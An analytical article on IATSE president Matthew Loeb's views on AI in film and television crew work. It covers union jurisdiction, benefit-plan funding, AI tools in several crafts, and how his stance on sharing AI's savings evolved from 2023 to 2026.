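# Matthew Loeb on AI, automation and film crew jobs

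## Loeb, his union and the crafts exposed to AI

Matthew D. Loeb is an American labor leader who has been president of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), the union for behind-the-scenes crews in film, television, theater, concerts and broadcasting, since 2008. He has argued since 2023 that these crews should use artificial intelligence (AI) tools themselves, keep control of the work the tools change, and get a share of the money the tools save. He signed the crews' main contract with the Hollywood studios, and talks on its replacement are due in spring 2027.

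Loeb started out as a scenic artist, painting and finishing sets. TheWrap's *Matthew Loeb Secures Another Term as IATSE International President at Union Convention* mentions *Jacob's Ladder* and *Malcolm X* among his films. According to IATSE's official biography, *Matthew D. Loeb*, he joined the scenic artists' branch, Local 829, in 1989 and began working for the international union in June 1994. He became its first director of film and television production, then a vice president in 2002. The executive board elected him president on July 31, 2008. He also sits on the board of the Motion Picture Industry Pension and Health Plans, which depend largely on payments tied to crews' working hours, so he sees how lost work affects the plans as well as the union.

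In 2025 Loeb won another four-year term at the union's convention in Honolulu. IATSE has no term limits, and TheWrap reported that he ran unopposed, so the vote is a poor guide to what members think of his position on AI.

### The union and its Hollywood contract

IATSE (2026) puts its membership at more than 170,000 in the United States and Canada. Members work in at least 80 crafts, from animator to stagehand, according to *AI Insight Forum*, the written statement that union official Vanessa Holtgrewe (2023) gave to a US Senate forum on AI. In film and television, these jobs are called "below the line" because production budgets have a line separating writers, directors, producers and lead actors from everybody else. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, counts camera work, sound mixing, production design, costumes, lighting and logistics among the crew jobs.

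IATSE members belong to a "local", a branch for one craft or area. Editors are in Local 700, for example, and animation workers are in Local 839, the Animation Guild. The union negotiates the Basic Agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming companies. Each Hollywood local also has its own agreement on pay scales and duties, which is subject to the Basic Agreement. IATSE's *Basic Agreement of 2024* treats all the crafts it covers as "an indivisible and integral bargaining unit" and the employers as a single unit.

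The agreement names 14 West Coast studio locals. IATSE's *Negotiations Update*, issued during the 2024 talks, counted 13, with roughly 50,000 workers. The difference is probably the Animation Guild, which has a separate agreement with the AMPTP. When members ratified the main contracts in 2024, IATSE noted that the animation agreement would expire on August 16, more than two weeks after the others. A deal on AI in the Basic Agreement therefore does not by itself settle the AI terms for animators.

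The current Basic Agreement runs from August 1, 2024 through July 31, 2027. Either side can ask to renegotiate by giving written notice by May 1, 2027, and talks must then start within 30 days. The Area Standards Agreement, a companion contract for crews elsewhere in the country, also ends on July 31, 2027, according to the IATSE (2024) memorandum.

The expiry date matters because IATSE promises in the Basic Agreement not to sanction a strike by the studio locals while it runs, unless a producer commits a material breach. Most of the union's leverage therefore falls in the weeks around the deadline. Loeb used that leverage in the last round of talks, when he told the Los Angeles Times (2024) in April 2024 that if there was no agreement to send to members by July 31, the next step would be a strike authorization vote.

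In June 2026, IATSE Local 728, the lighting technicians' branch, told its members that the writers', actors' and directors' unions had each negotiated a four-year deal ahead of IATSE's next round of bargaining. It said they had accepted the longer term in return for gains elsewhere, including on benefit money and AI. The local expects the same issues to dominate its own talks.

### Why jurisdiction matters

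Jurisdiction is the work that a contract reserves for members of a given union or local. Under the Basic Agreement, the local agreements list the crafts and duties covered. Anyone a producer hires in Los Angeles County to do that work must join the union, or at least offer to pay its dues, within 30 days. Producers must give preference to people with experience under the contract, who are listed on an industry roster. A worker normally qualifies for the roster after 30 days of covered work within a year. Covered work also comes with union pay scales and payments into the benefit plans.

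If a task comes off the list, all of this is lost with it, along with some of the union's power to strike. A craft union can stop a production only if the studio cannot get the work done without its members. A studio has less to fear from a walkout if it can buy the same result from a software company or have a producer's assistant generate it with a prompt. Who operates an AI tool can therefore matter more to a craft union than whether the studio may use it.

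The contract has some older defenses that were not written with AI in mind. It defines a motion picture to include one made by any "means, methods or devices" adopted in the future, so replacing a camera with a video generator does not take a film outside the agreement, though this definition does not determine whom the studio has to hire. The contract also limits subcontracting. If a type of covered work has never gone to outside firms, a producer that wants to send it out must notify IATSE and use a firm whose labor costs are no lower than the union's.

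But there is an exception for producers that lack "the requisite technology, facilities or equipment" to do the work. An AI service that a studio cannot run itself might qualify, though an arbitrator would have to decide. Under the 2024 AI article, employees whom a producer assigns to use an AI system stay covered by the contract while they do so.

Many visual effects workers have had no jurisdiction to defend and first need a contract. IATSE is still organizing them company by company. Ray (2026), in *'Star Wars' On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*, reported in July that a group from several *Star Wars* productions had joined the union to bargain.

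### How working hours pay for pensions and health care

Film crews move from job to job, so no single employer looks after their health insurance or retirement. Instead, each producer pays into shared industry plans for every hour a crew member works or has a guarantee of work. These are the hourly contributions. The Basic Agreement sets lower rates for producers that the plans class as "$15 Million Contributors" and higher ones for most others. The main rates for August 2, 2026 to July 31, 2027 are:

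| Payment per hour | "$15 Million Contributors" | Most other producers |
|---|---|---|
| Health plan, working members | $8.003 | $12.773 |
| Health plan, retired members | $0.30 | $0.86 |
| Pension plan | $1.8065 | $1.8065 |
| Total | about $10.11 | about $15.44 |

In addition, about 31 cents an hour goes toward dental and vision care for working and retired members, and 6 percent of the scale wage goes into an individual retirement account.

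If an AI tool removes one 60-hour week of work from a production, the plans lose about $607 at the table's rates for a producer in the first column and about $926 for one in the second. The worker loses a week's pay and a week's credit toward benefits. The cost of running the health plan does not fall just because an editing job got shorter.

Crews were thinking about the plans well before AI became a bargaining issue. In 2024 they sought at least $670 million in extra funding, the Los Angeles Times reported. The resulting contract raises the lower health rate by about 40 percent over its term, from $5.713 to $8.003 an hour. If consultants project that the reserves for working members' health care will drop below six months of costs, IATSE must first divert up to 1 percent from wages or the individual accounts. Employers must raise their payments only if that fails and the projection falls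 below four months.

Hours were already scarce. Production jobs in Los Angeles fell by more than 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Hannan. It would be wrong to attribute that decline to AI. At a University of California, Irvine panel in October 2026, the media scholar Miranda Banks argued that AI had arrived in an industry "already fractured by the streaming gold rush" (reported in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script*). But the decline leaves the plans less room to absorb further losses, whatever causes them.

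The plans' other source of income is residuals, payments due when a finished film or program sells again in a later market. Actors and writers get residuals personally, but Holtgrewe explained to the senators that IATSE members' residuals go to the health and pension plans.

If a studio licenses a theatrical film to free television for $1 million, under the Basic Agreement it deducts a flat 40 percent for distribution costs and pays residuals of 9 percent on the remaining $600,000, or $54,000. Residuals depend on the film's sales, not on the crew's hours, so in principle a film that AI had made cheaper to produce could still generate them. But the studio owes nothing on a film unless it employed at least two people under the IATSE contract or those of its sister unions, the Basic Crafts. The residual terms for putting theatrical and television productions online expire with the contract on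 July 31, 2027, so the two sides have to negotiate them again.

Earlier contracts also used hourly payments to deal with new machines. They set aside up to a cent an hour to retrain people who had lost work to "electronic technology", which included videotape.

### What AI tools do in four crafts

Crews in visual effects, animation, editing and sound work mostly on digital files, so these crafts are the obvious places for AI tools to arrive early. The evidence is fairly concrete for visual effects and editing but much thinner for animation and sound.

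Rotoscoping is the visual effects task of tracing a figure's outline frame by frame so that artists can change the background or put something behind the figure. Specialist roto artists, many of them juniors, normally do this. The work is slow, and productions have had reason to limit it. Hogg (2026) reported in *Unearthing Notable Nuggets of the AI Gold Rush* that the colorist Seth Ricart and the cinematographer Zak Mulligan have developed an AI tool that makes it economical to rotoscope characters through an entire film. Some of that would be work that no one could afford before. But neither developer is a roto artist, and tools like this could as easily shift the task to another craft as automate it entirely.

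*The Limits of Disruption*, an academic study that drew on interviews with effects workers and on news coverage from January to June 2025, is more cautious. It found AI useful mainly for early ideas and quick prototypes. Using it for finished images was harder because they have to match from shot to shot and meet strict standards, and because studios worried about legal risk. That was a fair assessment in mid-2025, but the tools have had well over a year to improve since.

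In editing, the clearest example is assistant editors. They prepare the footage by lining up the shots from different cameras, labeling the clips and often putting together a first rough version. In April 2026 the company Eddie AI demonstrated a product called Night Shift at the NAB broadcasting trade show. According to the newsletter AIography, an assistant hands over the day's footage in the evening, and by 8 a.m. the software has synchronized and logged it, separated the interviews from the supporting shots and built a rough cut.

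This was a vendor's demonstration, and an assistant still handed over the files, but the work it showed is a good part of the job through which many editors learn the trade. Queen Mary University of London's *BECTU map*, which charts AI's effects on British crew jobs, marks assistant editors as particularly vulnerable and warns that entry-level jobs in post-production are disappearing.

Holtgrewe told the Senate forum in November 2023 that productions under IATSE contracts were already using AI in "operations on animated projects", but she did not name a task. She worried that studios might hire animators as freelancers just to correct AI-generated material, rather than to create the movement and drawings themselves, as animators do today.

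In sound, one task that software has taken on is transcription, turning recorded speech into searchable text, which transcribers and assistant editors otherwise do by hand. The International Documentary Association lists it among the AI features of common editing platforms such as Adobe Premiere Pro and DaVinci Resolve. Transcription is peripheral to sound work, though, and very different from designing or mixing a soundtrack. Sound editors belong to Local 700 along with picture editors, and *Facing the Future*, an article in the local's magazine, *CineMontage*, describes both groups as struggling with tools that could change their jobs or reduce the number of them.

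### The record of Loeb's views

Loeb's statements on AI are scattered. He signs the opening column of *The Official Bulletin* (2026), the quarterly magazine of his union, IATSE, whose latest issue came out on October 6. His other statements are in a report to the union's convention, interviews with journalists, a speech at a rally and many press releases. These sources deserve different weight, because a signed column is a considered statement of policy, while a press release quotation is usually a sentence or two written to accompany somebody else's news.

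Other IATSE officers also speak about AI. When the union announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation on December 4, 2026, to study AI's effect on entertainment workers, it quoted Jillian Arnold, its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer, rather than Loeb.

Loeb usually talks about all the crafts at once. When he announced the union's AI commission in 2023, he compared AI to the coming of sound and color film and promised to protect "our members and all entertainment workers". Holtgrewe quoted this passage to the senators. Speaking this broadly is natural enough for the president of a union with 80 crafts and one indivisible bargaining unit, but it also means he seldom has to explain how his argument would work for a roto artist or an assistant editor.

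Loeb sometimes singles out a craft. When visual effects workers at Apple Studios won their first IATSE contract in October 2026, he said it was "long past time" that such workers had the protections many of their colleagues enjoy. The Labor Heritage Foundation (2026) reprinted his remarks in *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract*. He talked mostly about pay standards, benefits and rest, and mentioned technology last, in a phrase about protections "as new technology changes the industry".

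## Loeb's argument that crews should share in AI's gains

Loeb made his fullest public case on AI in the weeks before the 2024 contract talks. In February, Gene Maddaus questioned him about AI, subcontracting and money for the benefit plans in *IATSE Chief Matthew Loeb Talks Strike Threat, AI and Union Priorities*, an article for the trade paper Variety. On March 3, the day before bargaining began, Loeb told a rally in a Los Angeles park, "We want some of the spoils of artificial intelligence."

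The interview is much better evidence of what Loeb meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood crew members take center stage as IATSE negotiations kick off* (2024) reports that thousands of crew members and supporters came to the rally, but it quotes Loeb on fairness and a living wage, not on AI. The "spoils" line comes from a Variety article of April 3. Craig (2024) reprinted its opening in *Today's AFL-CIO Press Clips*. Variety added only that Loeb thought AI could make members' jobs easier. Its headline shortened his demand to "We Want the Spoils", which overstates what he asked for.

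### From a tool to a shared gain

Maddaus asked whether AI was a threat to IATSE's members. "I wouldn't use the word threat," Loeb replied, and said that they saw it as a challenge. But Written By's *Union Town* report on the rally lists preserving jobs "against the threat of AI" among the priorities that IATSE and Teamsters representatives gave for the talks. Loeb started from the view that AI would be a tool, but said the union had to negotiate its use and take a "human-based approach" to it. He was still calling AI systems "new tools" in October 2026, when IATSE (2026) announced Jillian Arnold's appointment as its technology officer.

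Describing AI as a tool matters because a tool needs an operator, who can be a union member. The description fits a rotoscoping program that an artist steers shot by shot better than it fits Eddie AI's overnight editing product, which runs after the assistant editor hands over the footage and goes home. Loeb did not say in the interview whether his argument still holds when the tool runs unattended.

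He went on to say that the crafts should control "the things that have to date been produced as a result of their jobs". This claim covers what a craft produces, whatever the method. If scenic artists have always supplied the painted backdrop, they should still be in charge when an image generator supplies it. That makes the claim more durable than a list of duties, which can go out of date when the equipment does. But it is harder to apply when several crafts contribute to the same result. A scenic artist, an art director and a visual effects artist could all claim the generated backdrop, and Loeb's principle provides no way to choose between them.

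Loeb warned of "erosion or potential erosion of our craft". Erosion can happen without anyone being replaced outright. An assistant editor might lose the logging, then the synchronizing, then the first rough cut, and keep the same job title but have far fewer days of work.

When Maddaus asked what else would matter in the talks, Loeb raised subcontracting, separately from AI, as "a security issue". He said new technology had allowed employers to contract out work that traditionally belonged to his members. By May, IATSE was listing AI and subcontracting among the topics of the same bargaining week, and Loeb was saying much of the old contract language "no longer works for our members".

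He did not explain how this bears on AI's gains, but the connection is fairly simple. If a studio sends a job to an outside AI service, the studio and the vendor divide the savings. The crew doesn't get a shorter day because it isn't doing the work.

Loeb wanted "umbrella protection" with the same negotiated terms for every craft, although he acknowledged in the February interview that a painter's or carpenter's problem differs from a sound mixer's or an editor's. He had made a similar point in January 2024 at a labor panel during the CES technology show in Las Vegas, where he said each of the 13 Hollywood locals faced its own risks, according to a Hollywood Reporter story carried by Storyfa (2024).

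There is a good case for common AI terms across crafts. A small local has little power by itself, and a studio could use weak terms in one craft to draw work away from another. But contract language broad enough to cover a carpenter may do little for an editor. Some crafts were also already more exposed than others. The Los Angeles Times cited a January 2024 Animation Guild study that put sound editors, re-recording mixers and several kinds of broadcast, audio and video technician among the workers most at risk of disruption within three years.

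In his column for the second-quarter 2024 issue of IATSE's *Official Bulletin*, Loeb described a committee of local leaders whose chairs worked with him on the terms of the union's AI proposals. The AFL-CIO, the national labor federation, helped them bring in a team at Carnegie Mellon University to advise on law, training, ethics and the likely effect on jobs. An expert from UCLA also sat in on bargaining sessions when the companies brought their own experts.

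Loeb concluded that some of AI's efficiencies should reach the crews. In February he said he hoped they would "filter down", and at the rally he described this as something "we want".

Loeb made these points while answering questions and never set them out as a single argument, but together they make a stronger case than the "spoils" line does alone. AI saves a studio money when the same film needs less labor. If crews operate the tools under their own contract, the saving appears in their working week, where the union can bargain over it as it does over pay and rest. Once the work has left the contract, the union has no working week to bargain over, so crews need control of the tools before they can bargain for a share of the savings.

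The argument lacks a reason why the saving should go to the crew rather than to the company that paid for the software. Operating a machine has never by itself entitled anyone to a share of what it saves. Loeb came closest to a reason when he cited the industry's ability to pay. In a statement backing the musicians' union in its own studio talks, released by IATSE, he called film and television "an industry that can afford to provide dignity and security" to everyone who works in it. That supports paying crews more in general, but it doesn't establish how much of an AI saving is theirs, so their share depends on bargaining power.

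### Why actors' terms do not fit crews

By the time Loeb spoke to Variety, the writers and actors had reached AI deals with the studios. At the January panel he said IATSE would study those deals and see "if we can draw from that", according to a Deadline story carried by TVNewsCheck. Maddaus then asked whether he wanted what the actors had sought, which was to know when studios use AI and to be paid for it.

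Loeb said that his members' issues were "a little bit different". A studio that copies an actor's face or voice is using something that belongs to the actor, who can refuse or name a price. Loeb said crew members get residuals but no extra pay for licensing, images or copyright. He was concerned that the technology would erode their work.

Edward Luís García, a costumer at the rally, gave the Los Angeles Times an example. He had worked on the second *Space Jam* film, where the production scanned all of the background actors. "That directly takes jobs out of costumers' hands," he said. Under the actors' contract, a performer whose digital replica appears in a scene gets paid for the days of filming it replaced. The costumer, makeup artist and hairstylist who would have prepared that performer get nothing for those days. A right of consent over copying would not help them, because nobody copied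 their work.

The contrast is less sharp than Loeb suggested in February. In April 2024, he issued a statement supporting a bill by Representative Adam Schiff that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. He said that entertainment workers must have consent over new technologies in their workplaces and be fairly compensated when AI developers train on their work. The statement appeared in the same issue of the IATSE magazine as his column on the talks.

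So Loeb was also asking Congress for consent and payment, but for the use of crews' work in AI training. Those payments would compensate crews for past work that went into building an AI system, while the spoils he asked for at the rally would come from the labor that studios save by using one. Holtgrewe noted an obstacle to training payments in the first-quarter 2024 issue of the IATSE magazine, which is that members do not own the copyrights to the works they help create. If the copyright owner were paid, members would receive some of the money only if a law or contract required the owner to share it.

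### Less pressure, new jobs and money

Loeb named or implied three kinds of gain, and he was clearest about the first, relief at work. He told Maddaus that he hoped AI would "take some pressure off" the daily demands on crews. Elsewhere in the interview, he said he wanted rest rules to give people a chance to sit down, have a meal and see their families before returning to work. AI could plausibly help with that, given that film workers described weeks of 60 hours and more to the Los Angeles Times. But Loeb didn't specify a number of hours or propose a rule that time saved by AI must shorten the day. Without such a rule, a producer can use the saved time to shrink the crew or demand more from it.

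He was vaguer about new jobs. "Sometimes new jobs are created with new technology," he said, without naming a job or saying who would get it. New jobs help IATSE only if its contracts cover them, and they help displaced roto artists only if those artists can do the work. The union had addressed both points in general terms the summer before in its *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023), committing itself to organizing workers in new related job classifications and asserting its members' right to adequate training.

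The third gain is money, though almost the only evidence for it is Loeb's word "spoils." Reading the word as money is reasonable because he also used it in his statement on the musicians, where "an appropriate share of the spoils of streaming" that the studios and streamers had reaped plainly meant revenue. For AI, he specified no percentage, bonus or fund, and no way to measure what a studio had saved.

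Eight months before the rally, the *Core Principles* had already given the union's AI commission the task of considering how contracts, laws and training could ensure that "the fruits of increased productivity" were "shared equitably among all stakeholders". The wording is the union's, not Loeb's, and "all stakeholders" presumably includes the studios.

On March 7, four days after the rally, the union's negotiators discussed their AI proposals with the studios. According to IATSE's *Week One*, the goal was to protect workers' jobs, creative works, data, privacy and safety. That list does not include Loeb's demand for a share of the savings. A short public update would not describe every proposal, but the omission fits with how little Loeb had said about the money.

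### A hypothetical example: saving 100 hours

Suppose, for example, ten people on a production each work 50 hours a week, and an AI tool cuts the total work by 20 percent, from 500 hours to 400. The producer could keep all ten people at 40 hours each and still pay them for 50, or keep eight people at 50 hours and let two go.

The table is based on a flat wage of $50 an hour with no overtime premium, and on the lower of the two current rates for hourly contributions, about $10.11. It leaves out the cost of the AI tool, the smaller dental and vision payments, and the percentage of wages that goes into individual retirement accounts.

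| Per week | Before AI | Ten people at 40 hours, full pay | Eight people at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Wages | $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Hourly contributions | $5,055 | $4,044 | $4,044 |
| Producer's saving | none | $1,011 | $6,011 |

If the producer cuts the crew to eight, the producer keeps nearly all of the gain and two people lose their jobs. That conflicts with Loeb's statement after the 2023 Senate forum, printed in IATSE's magazine, that AI "should not lead to job losses". Keeping all ten is consistent with it. Everyone keeps their job at full pay and gets ten more free hours a week, which is about as good a version of "less pressure" as a crew could expect.

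Yet the health and pension plans lose $1,011 a week, or 20 percent, either way. When the ten stay on, the producer saves only that amount. At the higher contribution rate, the plans lose about $1,544 a week.

Higher wages would not replace the plans' lost contributions. Suppose the eight remaining workers won the whole $5,000 in saved wages, an extra $625 each. The plans would still collect contributions on only 400 hours. To bring in the original amount, the hourly contribution rate would have to rise by 25 percent, from about $10.11 to $12.64. A union that protects only its members' pay gives the plans no share of the gain and probably leaves them worse off. The plans' costs might eventually fall if the two workers who were let go lost their coverage, but no union would consider that a benefit.

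The result holds only if the guaranteed week shrinks along with the work. Producers owe contributions on guaranteed hours too, so if the ten kept a 50-hour guarantee and went home early, the plans would still receive money for 500 hours. For crew members on weekly "on call" schedules, the contract between IATSE and the studios counts a five-day week as 70 hours however long the days are. Ten such people would bring in contributions on 700 hours even if AI shortened their days, but cutting the crew to eight would reduce that to 560.

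Cheaper production could also lead to more of it. If a job that used to take 500 hours takes 400, studios would have to make a quarter more to restore the lost hours. That may happen in time, but production jobs in Los Angeles are already declining, so it would be risky for a benefit plan to count on it.

Loeb told Maddaus that the union would also seek residuals from streaming, to give the plans "a more stable and consistent funding mechanism" than hourly payments had provided. He was thinking of the pandemic and the strikes, when crews' hours stopped. He did not mention AI, but residuals would also keep funding the plans if AI shortened the crew's week.

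## How his message changed from 2023 to 2026

Loeb's basic advice to crews, to learn the AI tools and keep the work, has changed little since 2023. By 2026 he was describing AI as a bigger change than he had at first and giving members more specific instructions. But he did not repeat his 2024 request for a share of the savings in his main column on AI that year. The union has often used harsher language about AI than Loeb, its president, has.

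### The commission and the Core Principles

Loeb announced the IATSE Commission on Artificial Intelligence in May 2023, the month Hollywood's writers went on strike. He called it part of a "commitment to embracing new technologies" and promised to equip members with the skills to adapt. IATSE said the commission would include members, academics and people from the technology industry, and would report to the union's executive board at the end of July. The announcement already contained the line about sharing AI's productivity gains "equitably", but in the union's text rather than in Loeb's quotation.

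His comparison with sound and color film was optimistic. Both gave film crews new equipment to run, but sound also put the musicians who accompanied silent films out of work, so even then only the people who got to run the new equipment benefited. Neither technology was mainly a way to make the same film with fewer people, which is what crews fear from AI.

The union published its Core Principles on July 5, more than three weeks before the commission's report was due, so they were a starting position rather than a response to its findings. IATSE warns in them that AI "threatens" to change employers' business models and disrupt members' livelihoods. It also promises to "embrace new technologies", and says AI should be a tool for members without causing job losses or becoming a way to "circumvent the union altogether". Duke University reads this as an embrace of AI on condition that members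 keep their jobs. That is a fair reading, although the union did not say what it would do if members lost jobs to AI.

Loeb's own comment in IATSE's accompanying press release was milder. He said that the stakes were high for members in all crafts and that the union's efforts were "already well underway". Seven months later, in the Variety interview, he declined to call AI a threat.

This was not quite a reversal, because the Core Principles do not carry his signature and they describe the "implementation" of AI as threatening, meaning what employers do with it. Someone can worry about that and still regard the software as a tool. But the tone did change, probably deliberately. Loeb was weeks away from bargaining with the studios, and he wanted crews to operate AI systems themselves, which is harder to ask of people after telling them that the systems threaten their livelihoods.

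### The 2025 convention

By the time the union met in Honolulu in July 2025, Loeb had other worries. In the opening address of his report to the delegates, printed in the third-quarter *Official Bulletin* (IATSE, 2025), he dealt with AI in a few sentences. He recalled that AI had been central to the writers' and actors' strikes and then to IATSE's own bargaining, and he praised the union's AI committee. Elsewhere in the report, he said IATSE was working with UNI-MEI, a global federation of entertainment unions of which he is president, for a "human-centered approach" that would limit AI's effect on jobs.

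Loeb also discussed why film and television work had not recovered. He mentioned the strikes and the end of the streaming boom, and he called the move of production overseas, driven largely by foreign tax incentives, "a primary cause" of the slowdown. He did not list AI among the causes. He described the 2024 agreement as "perhaps the best contract in memory" and named wages, working conditions, benefits and residuals as major gains, but did not mention its AI terms.

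In explaining why studios go abroad, he told the delegates that studios choose locations mainly on cost, and that it was "simply naive" to expect patriotism or charity from them. He did not apply this argument to AI, but if he is right, studios will also use AI wherever it is cheaper and share the savings only when a contract makes them. This is probably the best argument for the demand he made in 2024.

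The delegates had similar priorities. Catoline reported in *IATSE Convention Commits to the Fight to Bring Jobs Home* that a federal tax incentive for filming in the United States topped the agenda. Scott George, who runs the editors' Local 700, called the loss of jobs to overseas competition "the biggest threat our industry has ever faced", even though his members are among the most exposed to AI. They could already see shows sending picture and sound editing abroad. Loeb kept up the campaign, joining federal lawmakers at a hearing on American film production in March 2026, according to an IATSE headline.

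In Honolulu, Loeb used the phrase "threats to labor" to describe the Trump administration's treatment of unions and the agencies that protect workers. He noted that some people thought these threats were existential.

The delegates took a harder line on AI than their president. They unanimously adopted Resolution 44, which had begun at a meeting of District 2, the regional group that includes Local 700. It cites research commissioned by locals as showing that AI poses "a distinct threat to labor forces in the entertainment industry". It then commits the locals to:

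- "prioritizing human employment whenever possible", whatever the technology;
- supporting laws that reduce the harm to jobs;
- opposing the training of AI on members' work without consent and compensation;
- working together for the most protective AI language in future contracts.

The delegates also acknowledged that AI would affect crafts differently and that many locals, but not all, had won AI terms. In a summary of the convention, IATSE mentioned advocacy for "protections and training" to soften AI's effects, but Resolution 44 does not cover retraining.

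The resolution is official policy because the convention is the union's supreme governing body, so it carries more weight than an officer's remark. But it binds the locals, not the studios, and "whenever possible" leaves much open to dispute. It also rests on a different premise than Loeb's 2024 demand. If human employment comes first, a tool that cuts the hours on a film does harm that the union should limit. In 2024, Loeb treated the same tool as a source of gains that the union should help divide. A shorter week at full pay for the whole crew would satisfy both the resolution and Loeb's demand, but cutting the crew and paying the remaining workers more would satisfy only the demand for a share.

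### Defending state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, the union was also fighting a proposal in Congress to stop states from enacting or enforcing AI protections for ten years. The ban was part of a large Republican budget bill. IATSE joined the AFL-CIO and 18 other labor groups in backing a letter that asked senators to drop it, and argued that state rules dealt with problems such as worker surveillance, digital impersonation and job loss caused by algorithms. IATSE members called their representatives, and a bipartisan amendment removed the ban before the bill passed.

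IATSE (2025) described this in the fourth-quarter *Official Bulletin* as the one significant victory in a bill it otherwise opposed. In his column in the same issue, "Engage in Activism", Loeb urged members to get involved in politics. He listed AI legislation among causes ranging from safety regulations to tax incentives, but did not say what the legislation should do.

The issue came back in December 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and withhold money from states whose laws the administration disliked. In its response, IATSE agreed with the White House that the country needed a national framework and that federal policy should protect copyright. But it objected that blocking state laws before Congress had acted would leave workers with neither state nor federal protection. The union said this "directly threatens" its members' livelihoods. The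 statement does not name or quote Loeb.

The state laws would help crews only a little. The union's examples were a Colorado law on bias in automated decisions, Florida's policies on political advertising and deepfakes, and two New York laws on consumer protection and AI transparency in film. As the union described them, none reserves work for crew members or requires a studio to share its savings from AI. A disclosure rule might help a local find out where a production had used AI, but the local would still need a contract to act on that information. IATSE had recognized this in the Core Principles, calling bargaining the primary route because legislation "could take years or may never come at all".

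According to IATSE Local 695, the branch for production sound and video engineers, Loeb and other IATSE officers commented on a set of AI principles for the labor movement. The principles covered training, transparency and a say for workers in AI research, but the officers' comments emphasized copyright, even though crew members rarely own copyrights.

### What "Changing Times" asks of members

Loeb returned to AI at length in "Changing Times", his column for the first-quarter 2026 *Official Bulletin*. Of his four columns from the third quarter of 2025 through the second quarter of 2026, it is the only one about AI. As a signed column, it is better evidence of his settled view than the 2024 interview.

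He began with jurisdiction, arguing in the text IATSE printed that crews have always claimed the methods that create "the product of our work", even when the tools change. This is close to what he told Variety in 2024. He added that the union had been "largely successful" in the past when employers argued that a new method fell outside the contract, winning through bargaining, grievances and arbitration. He gave no example, so readers could not judge how similar those disputes were to the ones AI will cause.

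Loeb then wrote that AI would "likely be the most profound technological advancement to date". This implicitly ranked it above sound and color, to which he had compared it in 2023. If he is right, the union's success with earlier technologies is a weaker guide to what happens next, but much of his confidence in the column is based on that success.

He was hopeful about AI outside the film industry, mentioning medicine, hunger and climate change. He then wrote about the value of work and the "identity and dignity" it gives people. This differs from the argument about savings because money can replace a lost wage, but a scenic artist paid to stay home is no longer practicing the craft. An appeal to dignity therefore supports keeping people at work, which puts the column closer to Resolution 44 than to Loeb's own call for the spoils.

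Loeb told members to notify the union if they saw or heard that a production would use AI for a task related to their department's work. If they could do the task with the technology, he said, they should "claim it and do the job". He also wanted crews to establish "consistent and uniform practices" that would keep them relevant.

On Loeb's advice, a scenic artist who hears that a producer's assistant is going to generate a backdrop would tell the local and offer to run the image generator. Who does the work could affect later disputes, because arbitrators often look at past practice when a contract's wording is unclear. A studio will struggle to argue that the task belongs to somebody else if scenic artists have generated the backdrops on ten productions, but it will have the better case if producers' assistants have. Loeb did not say this explicitly, but it is a good reason for crews to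 claim AI tasks early instead of waiting for the next contract.

Asking members to report AI use also makes the union less dependent on the studios for information. In 2023 it demanded that employers be open about their use of AI, but now crews could supply some of that information themselves. They can report only what they notice, though, and if a studio sends the work to an outside company or never hires the assistant editor, there may be nobody on the production to tell the local. Freelancers who need the same producer to hire them again may also prefer to keep quiet, and the column offers them no particular protection.

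The column also still leaves unclear which craft gets a task that several could claim, and the words "if you are able" make much depend on training. Loeb urged members to be so good that the employer would have "no alternative". That is sensible where a tool needs a skilled operator, but it isn't much help against software that does the job overnight. He finished by telling members to "keep doing what you're doing", which is odd advice about such a profound technology, though he presumably meant that crews should go on claiming new methods as they had before.

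In the column, Loeb does not ask for a share of the savings from AI. The table compares the column with his earlier statements and omits statements the union did not attribute to him.

| Loeb's statement on AI | Use the tools? | Keep control of the work? | Share the savings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission launch, May 2023 | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| Interview and rally, February and March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
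| Opening address to the convention, July 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| "Changing Times", first quarter 2026 | Yes | Yes | No mention |

Loeb may still want workers to share in the savings, even though his column doesn't mention them. The column is mostly advice for people at work, who can claim a task but can't negotiate a new pay formula on set. A union president also has little reason to publish his financial demands a year before bargaining. But an editor who follows the advice, claims an AI tool and finishes five days' work in three keeps the work but loses two days' pay, unless the contract says otherwise.

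### A technology officer and an outside partner

The union now has someone working full time on these questions. According to Jillian Arnold's column for IATSE Local 695, *Let's talk… Part 1*, Loeb announced her appointment as Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer on July 27, 2026, at an executive board meeting in Toronto. He announced it during the report of the AI commission he launched in 2023, which was therefore still active. TheWrap covered the appointment in October in *IATSE Names Jillian Arnold Union's First-Ever Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer* (Manfredi, 2026).

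Arnold is a video engineer who became president of Local 695 in 2020, and she chaired the union's AI subcommittee during the 2024 talks with the studios. Loeb said she would be "a resource and a voice" for members in both countries on policy and workplace problems, according to IATSE (2026). John Lewis, the union's director of Canadian affairs, said the union needs somebody in the job who can track the use of AI on both sides of the border, because companies that employ crews in both countries may introduce a system in one place and not another.

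This has already happened in animation. Steven Kaplan of the Animation Guild said in IATSE's *Bulletin de liaison des sections locales* (2026), the French edition of the second-quarter magazine, that AI had appeared in Vancouver before Los Angeles. His local could ask its Canadian colleagues how employers were using it, and in return he told them about the terms of the guild's new contract. Loeb's column in that issue was about unity between American and Canadian members and did not mention AI.

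Loeb has mostly talked about what crews should do once a tool arrives, while Arnold also wants workers to have a say in how companies develop it. A Hollywood Reporter excerpt carried by the Labor Heritage Foundation made this point in its headline, *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved*. In *Tech Meets Labor*, its response to a December 2023 partnership between the AFL-CIO and Microsoft, IATSE had already welcomed a plan for workers and labor leaders to give direct feedback on AI.

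She has also given members somewhere to send the reports that Loeb asked for. In her column, she wrote that she would spend the rest of 2026 preparing for the next contract talks, and she asked members what they were seeing on set so that their answers could shape the AI proposals. Like Loeb, she based her case partly on the dignity of work, but she drew that argument from Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI.

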